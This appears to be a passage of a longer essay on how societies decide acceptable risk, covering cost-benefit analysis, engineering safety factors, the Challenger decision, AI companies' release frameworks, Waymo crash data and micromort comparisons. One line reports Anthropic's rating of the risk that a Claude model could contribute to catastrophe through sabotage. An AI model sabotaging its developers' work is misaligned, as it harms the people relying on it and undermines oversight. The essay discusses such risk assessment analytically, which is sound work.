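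The choice of whose interests to count matters more here than any of the numbers. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count equally, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. A century's delay deprives billions of living people of their chance of a longer life, but it is short compared with the time humanity might survive.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

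Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. The American Flood Control Act of 1936, an early law requiring such comparisons, included benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue".

Like the offshore oil company, a developer may bear only part of the loss from an accident. In the three-release example, suppose the developer earns half the benefits and can lose at most its own value, $300 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 billion. Full release is then worth $3.5 billion to the developer and restricted release $2.85 billion. The developer therefore prefers full release, although restricted release would still be better for society as a whole.

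People outside the company will disagree among themselves too. In Jones's first model, with *γ* = 2 and a 2% yearly risk, the average American should refuse to run the AI. But someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times that consumption, so their expected loss is 5% against a gain of 10%, and they should want to run it. Bostrom likewise expects old, sick and poor people to want an earlier launch than young people who are already comfortable. Averages don't show these conflicts, and they may also obscure how far people's preferences are selfish. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis, found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity.

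An analyst can give extra weight to losses suffered by the poor or by people who get none of the benefits. These weights make the conflict visible, but the formula doesn't determine what they should be.

### Errors that other people can find

Defenders of formal analysis can admit all these weaknesses and still argue that the alternatives are worse. A manager who releases a model on a hunch also makes assumptions about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, but nobody else can check them. If the manager writes the assumptions down, critics can find mistakes and redo the calculation.

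In an online post, Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's first paper to let the planner pause AI while researchers make it safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. The program had stopped at a pause length that was better than similar lengths, without checking whether a very different one was better still. The corrected code showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases where the original code had not.

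That reply is strongest for mistakes in the arithmetic, because everyone can agree on the correction. Critics can also see that Jones chose *γ* = 2, but they can't prove that he should have chosen 1 or 3. A missing path to disaster is harder to spot, because no number on the page is wrong. But anyone who reads the three-stage calculation can see that it considers only terrorists, and can ask what else could cause a disaster.

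## Professional and engineering judgment

Most safety decisions leave no written calculation in which critics could find a gap. An engineer designing a staircase, for example, follows the building code, relies on experience where the code has no rule, and gives the client a staircase she considers safe. She doesn't estimate how many people will fall on it or what each fall will cost.

### How professionals settle safety

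When an engineer starts a design, a committee of engineers, manufacturers and officials has already made many of the safety decisions, such as the height of a step or the thickness of a boiler wall. The law often makes the committee's code compulsory. Where there is no code, professionals look to good practice, meaning what competent firms in the same trade already do. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also usually starts with good practice, and an employer who follows it seldom has to calculate the risk.

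The professional settles the rest with the client. Suppose a family in tornado country asks an architect for a house. The architect tells them that a reinforced shelter would cost $8,000, asks how much tornadoes worry them, and suggests strengthening the bathroom for $3,000 instead. They choose the bathroom. They have considered their objectives and compared several options, although nobody has stated a probability or put a price on a life.

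This works because the family that pays for the bathroom will also shelter in it. If the client is a chemical company and the people in danger live next door, the engineer can have the same careful conversation without hearing from anyone at risk.

### The trade-off inside a safety factor

Engineers often express caution as a *safety factor*, the strength of a structure divided by the load they expect it to carry. With a factor of 2, a beam expected to carry 10 tonnes is designed to hold 20 on average. The extra strength allows for weak steel, poor workmanship and anything else the engineer has misjudged.

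The factor doesn't state a probability of failure, but an invented example shows how the two are related. Suppose the strength of the beams follows a bell curve. If *F* is the safety factor and *v* is the standard deviation of strength as a fraction of the average, the load lies

(*F* − 1) ÷ (*F* × *v*)

standard deviations below the average strength. For a factor of 2 and a spread of 15%, this is 3.33, and about 0.043% of beams would be too weak. The table also shows the result for steel with a spread of 25%.

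| Safety factor | Cost of beam | Chance of failure, 15% spread | Chance of failure, 25% spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $100,000 | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| 2 | $120,000 | 0.043% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | $140,000 | 0.003% | 0.8% |

Suppose a collapse would cost $10 million, including the value of any lives lost. With the more consistent steel, raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 costs $20,000 and cuts the expected loss by about $127,000. Raising it again to 2.5 costs another $20,000 but cuts the expected loss by only about $4,000, so 2 is the best of the three.

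A committee that chose a safety factor of 2 from experience would have made the same trade-off without stating it. Its choice makes sense only if a collapse costs between about $1.6 million and $50 million. With the less consistent steel, raising the factor from 2 to 2.5 cuts the expected loss by about $145,000, so 2 is too low. Two beams can therefore comply with the same code even though one is about fifty times as likely to fail as the other.

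Real structures show the same gap between safety factor and risk. In *Probabilistic Stability Analysis of an Embankment on Soft Clay*, El-Ramly, Morgenstern and Cruden studied a trial embankment that the Malaysian highway authority built in 1989 and raised until it collapsed. At a height of 3.3 metres, its safety factor was 1.42, which engineers would normally have considered adequate, and its calculated chance of failure was about 1.4%. At 4.7 metres, the factor was 1.11, which means the calculated strength still exceeded the load, but the calculated chance of failure was 24%, and the embankment failed at that height.

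These percentages also rest partly on judgment, because the analysts had no statistics for some of the uncertainties and chose reasonable values. *Probability and Risk of Slope Failure* (Silva, Lambe and Marr, 2008) gives engineers a general way to convert a safety factor into a yearly probability of failure, based on historical records and experts' subjective estimates. Vardanega and Bolton (2016) point out that a safety factor in ground engineering may cover uncertainty about the soil's strength, but may also keep the soil from shifting enough to crack the building above. When one number serves both purposes, it is hard to tell how much protection it gives against either problem.

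### Several layers of protection

Engineers who distrust their estimates can also add more barriers. Nuclear engineers call this *defence in depth* and have practised it since the 1950s. They try to prevent accidents through good design, install safety systems to stop accidents that happen anyway, and surround the reactor with a containment building in case those systems fail.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives their combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers fails in one of every 100 emergencies. If the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together in one of every million emergencies. But if one emergency in 10,000 is a flood that disables all three, they will fail together about a hundred times as often.

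The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) describes two schools of thought about how many layers of protection are enough. "Structuralists" ask what would happen if a given barrier failed, and require a containment building however unlikely it is to be needed. "Rationalists" add layers to make up for what a risk analysis omits or leaves uncertain, and might conceivably accept a reactor without containment.

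The structuralist approach had served the industry well, but engineers overlooked some significant accident sequences until analysts modelled the plant as a whole. The committee complained that people had made "seemingly arbitrary appeals" to defence in depth to resist changes that the risk figures supported. It wanted limits on how much uncertainty could remain in a risk estimate, and said that setting them was a matter of policy, like setting the safety goals. Without such limits, an engineer who decides that three barriers are enough is making a policy decision.

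### The embankment near Boston

Codes and layers depend on experts having a fair idea of how much they don't know. In 1976 Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke tested this on a highway embankment in the tidal marshes north of Boston. They gave seven prominent geotechnical engineers detailed data on the site, including measurements from the early stages of construction, and asked how much more fill would make the embankment fail. It failed after 18.7 feet were added.

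According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. A review of expert judgment published by the NRC reports that even the engineers' wider ranges, which it describes as 95% intervals, missed in four of seven cases. Well-calibrated 95% intervals would miss about one time in 20.

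If seven engineers had independently given accurate 50% ranges, the chance of all seven ranges missing would have been one in 128. However, they were all predicting the same embankment, so one peculiarity of the clay could have caused all the misses. The misses are good evidence of overconfidence at that site but weaker evidence of overconfidence across the profession.

Before an embankment was built in Malaysia, the authorities invited thirty consultants to predict its height at failure. The predictions varied widely, although everyone had the same data. In another study in the NRC review, ten space experts estimated the reliability of various systems by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value, and 35 of their 80 ranges missed it.

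An engineer can build a safe embankment without knowing exactly at what height it would collapse, if she keeps it low enough that an error of several feet does no harm. But she has to decide how much margin to leave, and if she underestimates her own uncertainty, she will leave too little.

### Managers, engineers and the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest. He pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

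Shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two shuttles were lost. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. With the engineers' figure of one in 100, the chance would have been about 39%.

The estimates for the main engines support technical judgment less clearly. NASA's engineers put the risk of engine failure at one in 300, and management put it at one in 100,000. Engineers at the engines' manufacturer said one in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought one or two in 100 was reasonable. The experts closest to the engines were far more optimistic than the consultant. Feynman's evidence also came from conversations with a fairly small number of people, so we can't use it to generalize about how engineers and managers differ.

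Feynman also found that officials had misused the safety factor. Hot gas had burned a third of the way through one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets. Since tests suggested that a ring would hold until the damage was three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not expected the rings to burn at all. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

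The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of these decisions for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers first saw such damage on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the joint would still hold, and approved further flights. When worse damage appeared later, they compared it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures rather than knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule, and that each step looked reasonable after the one before.

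The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They couldn't prove that the cold was dangerous, and their managers overruled them.

Vaughan studied only one organisation, which she chose because of a disaster. Other organisations may tolerate small deviations for decades without harm, and few sociologists would study them. But NASA repeated the pattern before foam damage destroyed *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem.

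### Where judgment works well

Experts can be very good at estimating probabilities. The NRC review describes 17,514 forecasts of rain and snow by professional forecasters in Chicago. The probabilities they gave matched the actual frequencies almost perfectly. Doctors in intensive care units have also judged their patients' chances of survival well. Both groups make the same kind of prediction over and over, and soon learn whether they were right.

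The skill doesn't carry over easily, even within a profession. In another study, weather forecasters gave ranges for average temperatures and rainfall over the next few days, and the true value fell in the extreme 2% of their distributions 30% of the time. In a study of 1,531 patients, doctors greatly overestimated the chance of pneumonia. They may have done so out of caution, since sending a sick patient home is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

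Engineering codes improve slowly, as committees revise them after failures. After Hurricane Charley hit Florida in 2004, an insurers' research institute compared houses in one county built before and after the state tightened its codes in the mid-1990s. Owners of the newer houses filed about 60% fewer claims, and their claims were about 42% smaller, which implies roughly three-quarters less damage per house. Some of the difference may be due to age, since old roofs are weaker regardless of the code. Still, the committee's judgment seems to have protected many people who never saw a risk estimate.

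Reactor engineers get almost no such practice because serious accidents are rare. Their estimates therefore depend heavily on how they set up the problem. When eight European teams analysed the same reactor safety system, the highest estimate of its failure probability was 25 times the lowest. The ratio fell to 9 when all the teams used the same diagram of how the system could fail. It fell almost to 1 when they also used the same data, but that agreement doesn't show that the diagram was correct.

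### Who decides at OpenAI

Staff at AI companies are in the reactor engineer's position, but their technology is much younger. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own senior staff judges severe risks, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the group works.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the group a report on what the model can do. Test scores inform the decision on whether the model has reached a capability threshold, but the framework also calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how far to trust the tests. If the model has reached a threshold, a second report describes the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and the residual risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards.

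The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk, and can do so without the group's participation. He or his designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, also requires staff to record why they consider the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning out of date. They must allow "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI has used one such margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company couldn't rule this out. The framework doesn't specify how large a margin should be.

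OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a major model, though it may redact them. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendations. Outsiders can check whether the published results support the published reasons, and they can try to misuse the released model themselves. They usually can't test the version OpenAI uses to measure dangerous abilities, which doesn't refuse requests. If two members of the group had objected, outsiders might not learn of it.

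### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the word "low"

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards were adequate. They relied on reports from staff and comments from other experts, and informed the board. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, became the officer in 2024. Naming an officer makes it clear who is to blame for a bad decision, but Kaplan also has a large stake in the company's success.

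Google DeepMind promises "holistic" assessments that lead to an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves approval to internal councils. Outsiders see a summary of the evidence and the conclusion, but have no rule for getting from the evidence to the conclusion. "Holistic" may fairly describe how experts weigh evidence that doesn't fit on a single scale, but it also means that no particular test result has to change the decision.

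Professionals often state their conclusions about risk in words instead of numbers. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage as "very low but not negligible". Readers can't tell whether this means one in 1,000 or one in a million. In the example of the three ways to release a model, many people would use the same words for the 0.5% and 0.02% chances of catastrophe, although the first is 25 times the second.

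People who agree on the wording of a judgment may still have different odds in mind. In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Putting a number on the judgment would not make it better informed, and a figure like 0.03% could make it seem more precise than it is. A more modest improvement would be for these groups to practice as weather forecasters do, by checking their predictions against what happens. Before each release, members could write down how many ways around the safeguards they expect outside testers to find in the first month, and the company could publish how accurate they were. Poor accuracy would be a reason to leave wider margins, though good accuracy wouldn't prove that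 anyone can predict a catastrophe.

Developers should also watch for normalization of deviance. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Waiting until then to update is sensible if the company will know more by that point, but the people revising the standard will also know which model is about to fail it.

### Expertise and authority over values

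An engineer who reported every probability correctly could tell a factory that a guard would halve the risk to its workers, but her training wouldn't tell her whether the guard was worth £150,000. Knowing how a machine causes deaths doesn't give anyone special authority over how much others should pay to prevent them, which is partly why Fischhoff and colleagues objected to leaving such decisions to professionals.

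Defenders of professional judgment can reply that a hard trade-off often means the list of options is poor, and that experts are most likely to improve it. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued in the 1970s that companies should try to avoid keeping large stocks of dangerous chemicals before they spend money on containing them. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical was only an intermediate used to make the pesticide, and Kletz pointed out that the plant didn't need to store so much of it. A public meeting about how thick the tanks should be might never have considered storing less.

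This is a strong reason to have experts draw up options early, but it doesn't give them the right to choose among them. In the storage example, an engineer thought of the small tanks, but it was still up to the people who would pay and the people who might die to decide whether to accept one more expected death in return for $20 million.

The two jobs are hard to separate completely. An expert decides which ideas are worth mentioning, and may leave out one that she thinks nobody would pay for. Values also affect findings that seem purely technical. A company that treats a model as dangerous whenever it can't rule out danger will delay some harmless models, while one that waits for proof of danger will release some dangerous ones. To choose between these policies, a company has to judge which error is worse.

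The public can't debate every technical choice, so society has to delegate many of them. Engineers usually have some outside authority for making these choices. A legislature or city council adopts the building code, and in many places a licensed engineer has to sign the plans and can lose her licence for negligence. OpenAI chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group that judges its products, and they need no such licence. They may know more than anyone else about what a model can do, but the people who would bear the risk have not asked them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

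## Using past practice as the standard

People who don't want to leave the decision to experts can use bootstrapping, which judges a new technology against the dangers a society already lives with. Over decades, drivers, employers, courts and legislators have responded to familiar hazards by adding seat belts, banning some chemicals and leaving others in use. Bootstrapping assumes that this trial and error has produced an acceptable balance between risks and benefits, so a new technology is acceptable if it keeps to the same balance.

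### Revealed and implied preferences

*Revealed preferences* are the values people show through what they buy and do. If many people drive to work although the train is safer, an analyst may infer that the time they save is worth the extra danger to them. Economists use similar evidence to estimate the value of a statistical life, but bootstrapping uses it to find an acceptable level of risk.

Chauncey Starr tried to measure this level in 1969. For activities such as flying, hunting and driving, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits in dollars. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also found that the accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked his data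 in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how the analyst handled the data.

*Implied preferences* are the values behind past laws and rulings. In 1987 Curtis Travis and colleagues reviewed 132 American decisions on cancer-causing chemicals. Agencies always acted when the lifetime risk to an exposed person was above about four in 1,000, and almost never acted when it was below one in a million. Between those levels they generally acted when doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, so the risk they accepted depended partly on the cost of reducing it.

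Unlike a bare list of everyday dangers, both methods assume that somebody weighed the risks against the benefits.

### The French rule for new railways

French railway engineers use a simpler form of bootstrapping called *GAMAB* (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent one already running. French regulations call the principle GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. A 2003 decree made it compulsory for new urban systems such as metros and trams, according to STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport.

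The same principle now applies to driverless buses, taxis and lorries on set routes or in set areas, as STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains. The operator has to consider passengers, staff and third parties, and allow for current engineering practice, past experience and the traffic it can reasonably foresee on the route. It can rely on existing technical standards, compare its system with a reference system difference by difference, carry out a detailed risk analysis, or combine these methods.

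The word "overall" allows trade-offs. Suppose an old tram line kills four passengers and two pedestrians in ten years, and a new one would kill one passenger and three pedestrians in the same period. Total deaths fall from six to four, so on a natural reading the new line passes, even though pedestrian deaths rise from two to three.

The rule can also exclude a good option. Suppose cars cause five deaths per billion passenger-kilometres and the existing type of tram causes one. A cheaper type would cause 1.5, but the city could afford twice as much track. If the existing type replaced a billion passenger-kilometres of car travel, it would save four lives. The cheaper type would replace two billion and save seven, but GAMAB would rule it out because it is more dangerous than the existing one.

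### The human driver as a benchmark

The obvious benchmark for driverless cars is the human driver, but lawmakers have defined it in different ways. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". A 2022 European regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on current accident data.

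The average driver is a less demanding benchmark than a careful one. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash ten times as often as sober ones. If sober drivers have one crash per million miles, the average is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18

A car that only matched the average would therefore crash 18% more often than a sober driver.

The best recent data come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which published an analysis in September 2026 of more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous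 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles.

| Analysis | Human benchmark | What counts | Reduction for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Average driver, five areas | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo | Average driver, five areas | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| IIHS | All drivers, four cities | Crashes police would normally record | 68% |
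| IIHS | San Francisco drivers only | Crashes police would normally record | 35% |
| Insurance claims | All drivers | Bodily-injury claims | 92% |
| Insurance claims | Drivers of the newest cars | Bodily-injury claims | 90% |

#### Which drivers

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think it unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They suspect the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. The insurance comparison addresses much of this objection, because the reduction was nearly as large against the newest human-driven cars. But some drivers of those cars were still tired or drunk, so the result doesn't show how Waymo compares with careful people in new cars.

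#### Which roads

Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, excluding freeways. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them in the human average would make Waymo look worse even if its cars performed the same.

The comparison with human drivers also varies by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was too small to show much. A regulator in Austin would still have to decide whether to rely on the local result or on the better results from elsewhere.

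#### Which harms

A company has to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention. IIHS researchers judged that police would probably have recorded only 22% of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles. Human drivers also fail to report about a third of their injury crashes. Waymo applies a 32% correction for this, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If that means 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, dropping the correction would lower Waymo's 82% reduction to about 74%.

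Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car struck him, according to the Tucson.com article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Counting crashes this way avoids arguments about blame, but it includes some that a better driver could not have prevented. Crash totals also leave out harms such as blocked streets. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate figures can serve as public relations and make traffic jams and unusual incidents seem less important.

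Deaths are the hardest harm to compare because they are rare. If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about *e*⁻ʳⁿ. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average in 2013, it falls to 5% only after 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that companies would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that their cars are safe through test driving alone. A company therefore can't prove that its cars meet the benchmark for deaths until it has put many of them on the road.

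### Releasing cars early or waiting

A regulator could allow driverless cars on the road when they are barely safer than human drivers, or wait until they are much safer. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, described a model for comparing these policies by estimating yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. Users supply assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, how much people travel, and how safe ordinary cars become. The model doesn't predict which of these assumptions will prove right.

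Kalra and Groves used 500 scenarios to compare policies that allowed autonomous vehicles when they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. If autonomous cars that were 10% safer went on sale in 2020, they would be about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators kept the cars off the market until 2040, when they were nearly perfect, people would adopt them faster, but the cars would not reach 80% of miles driven until 2070. They would save 580,000 lives by then, about half as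 many.

Very few of those lives depend on the first cars being slightly safer. With 37,000 road deaths a year, as in 2016, cars that were 10% safer and drove a tenth of all miles would prevent about 370 of them. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of miles would prevent about 27,000. Early release therefore saves more lives mainly because it gets better cars onto more roads sooner.

Kalra herself wouldn't release the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She thought a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and that the right policy was probably somewhere in between. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the next year. Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless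 vehicles, though RAND says this did not influence the work.

The industry took a route that neither scenario described. Waymo kept control of its cars and expanded city by city, reaching about 4,000 cars by 2026. It went well beyond a 10% improvement without selling any cars to the public. A regulator who adopts the human-driver benchmark is therefore choosing one of several release policies, which also include stricter thresholds and gradual expansion.

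Fairness may still be a reason to keep the benchmark. Suppose self-driving cars that were 10% more dangerous than human drivers drove 1% of all miles, causing about 37 extra deaths a year. If the experience brought much safer cars a year sooner, it could save thousands of lives later. A policy that only counted lives would allow this, but someone could defend a fixed limit on the grounds that the people killed would have had no say.

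### When existing risks are a poor guide

People may never have accepted the risks they ran. For decades, many workers handled asbestos without knowing that it could kill them, and some who suspected it had no other job to go to. An analyst who studied their wages in 1950 might have wrongly concluded that they had accepted the danger.

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption more directly in 1978 by asking 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many of these activities and technologies should be safer. They were mostly members of one civic organisation and their spouses, so they don't represent the country, but their answers don't support the idea that society had already found the right balance.

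Past decisions also contradict one another. Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 life-saving measures on which the United States spent about $21 billion a year, averting about 57,000 deaths. They estimated in 1996 that the same money, spent on the most cost-effective measures, could avert about 60,000 more. A regulator looking for a precedent could justify either a cheap, neglected measure or an expensive, popular one. Averaging past decisions would not help much, because it would weight mistakes and successes equally.

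People sometimes accepted a risk only because they had no better option. Many Americans, for example, accepted the danger of driving because they had no other way to get to work. Suppose a second robotaxi company launches a car with 10% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It would beat the human benchmark, but on Waymo's figures it would have five times as many injury crashes as a Waymo car over the same distance. Under the French rule, a regulator could compare it with Waymo instead, since Waymo already provides a comparable service. Each improvement can then raise the standard for the next company, which keeps the benchmark up to date but makes it depend on who launched first.

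A new hazard may have no precedent. One faulty software update, for example, could affect thousands of driverless cars on the same night, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. Records of human crashes therefore don't show how often to expect such a failure or how much of it to tolerate. When no comparable system exists, French law permits a specific safety study, so the operator has to go back to analysis. Developers of frontier AI also have little history to use, though some use their competitors' models as a reference.

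### What trial and error can teach

Defenders of bootstrapping can reply that past practice reflects information no analyst could assemble. The speed limit on an old road may reflect complaints from residents, the needs of local shops, a bad crash twenty years ago and what drivers will obey. Perhaps nobody remembers all these reasons, and a model with a few inputs would miss most of them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes, and that demanding proof of safety beforehand prevents them from learning.

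This is a good argument when mistakes are small and people notice them quickly. It is much weaker for a chemical that causes cancer thirty years after exposure, or for an accident so large that letting even one happen in order to learn from it would be unacceptable.

Roads meet these conditions fairly well, and American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and about 1.2 in 2024. The decline suggests that people learn from experience, but it also makes any one year's death rate a doubtful standard. Setting the acceptable level for new cars at the 1966 rate would have allowed more than four times as many deaths per mile as there were in 2024.

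## Risk comparisons and natural background levels

A *risk comparison* sets one risk beside a familiar or natural one to show that the first is small or large. For example, a plant manager might tell the neighbours that driving to the meeting was more dangerous than living near the factory. The comparison requires only two numbers, whereas bootstrapping requires a record of risks that people have lived with and responded to.

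### Two lists of everyday risks

In 1979 the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson published a list of activities that each add one chance in a million to a person's risk of dying in any year. The table shows some of his entries, from the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Appendix B Tables List*.

| Activity | Cause of death |
|---|---|
| Smoking 1.4 cigarettes | Cancer, heart disease |
| Travelling six minutes by canoe | Accident |
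| Travelling 300 miles by car | Accident |
| Flying 1,000 miles by jet | Accident |
| Living two months in Denver | Cancer from cosmic radiation |
| Eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter | Liver cancer from a mould toxin |
| Living five years at the boundary of a nuclear plant | Cancer from radiation |

A one-in-a-million chance of death is called a *micromort*, a unit that Ronald Howard suggested in the 1970s. The mathematics magazine Plus gives the example of a general anaesthetic, which kills about one patient in 100,000 and so carries a risk of 10 micromorts.

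*Catalog of risks* (Cohen and Lee, 1979) converted risks such as accidents, disease, smoking and radiation into lost life expectancy, which is roughly the chance of dying from a cause multiplied by the years of life its victims lose. For example, motor vehicle accidents killed about 240 Americans per million each year, which adds up to a 1.7% chance of death over 70 years. If each victim loses about 35 years, the average person loses about 215 days. Cohen and Lee's own figure was 207 days.

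Lost life expectancy can rank risks differently from a count of deaths. In the early 1970s, falls killed about 16,300 Americans a year and drowning about 8,100. But Cohen and Lee's catalogue lists 39 days of lost life expectancy for falls and 41 for drowning, presumably because falls mostly kill old people.

Both lists mix risks based on counts, such as car crashes, with risks estimated from models, such as cancer from low doses of radiation. For reactor accidents, Cohen and Lee's catalogue gives a loss of 0.02 days using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate and 2 days using that of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a leading critic of nuclear power. Figures also change in later editions and copies. Iowa State University's *Radiation for Radionuclide Users* quotes Cohen's 1991 update, in which the loss from alcohol is 365 days instead of 130, although Americans' drinking had not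 risen by nearly that proportion. In the 1980 report by Fischhoff and colleagues, the car entry in Wilson's list is 150 miles instead of 300, which doubles the implied risk per mile.

### Cars and jets in four units

The same data can make either cars or jets look more dangerous. By Wilson's figures, driving carries a risk of one micromort per 300 miles and flying one per 1,000 miles. Suppose cars average 50 miles an hour and jets 500, a typical drive is 10 miles and a typical flight 1,000, and someone drives 10,000 miles a year and flies 2,000.

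| Unit | Car, micromorts | Jet, micromorts | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per mile | 0.0033 | 0.001 | Car, by 3.3 times |
| Per hour | 0.17 | 0.5 | Jet, by 3 times |
| Per trip | 0.033 | 1 | Jet, by 30 times |
| Per year | 33 | 2 | Car, by 17 times |

With the 150-mile figure, the jet is still more dangerous per hour, though only by half.

The right unit of risk depends on the decision. A woman who has to visit a city 300 miles away should compare the risks of driving and flying there, so the risk per hour is irrelevant. If the risk of flying is proportional to distance, flying is safer, at 0.3 micromorts against 1 for driving. But if nearly all the danger is in taking off and landing, a 300-mile flight is about as risky as a 1,000-mile one, and the two options are about equal. An official deciding which kind of travel most needs safety research would care more about the yearly totals.

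These figures are also averages. According to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, speeding home from a party just before dawn is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket.

### Natural radiation

Another kind of comparison uses natural levels as the benchmark. In 1978 the biologist Howard Adler and the physicist Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed using the variation in natural background radiation to set limits on man-made radiation. Americans then received an average of about 100 millirem a year from rocks, cosmic rays and their own bodies, not counting radon gas in the lungs. The dose varied from place to place, with a standard deviation of about 20 millirem, roughly the dose from two modern chest X-rays. They suggested this standard deviation as the limit.

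The comparison uses the variation in natural background radiation rather than the average because people can choose where to live. Hardly anyone considers the extra cosmic rays before moving to Denver, so an equal dose from another source should not worry people much either.

On a common modern estimate, radiation causes about a 5% chance of fatal cancer per 100,000 millirem. The risk from the proposed limit would then be

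20 ÷ 100,000 × 5% = 0.001%

or one in 100,000 a year. If a million people received that dose, about ten a year would eventually die of it. People who move to Denver may not know about the radiation, or may like the mountains enough to accept it. Neither explanation gives a power company permission to add the same dose for nothing.

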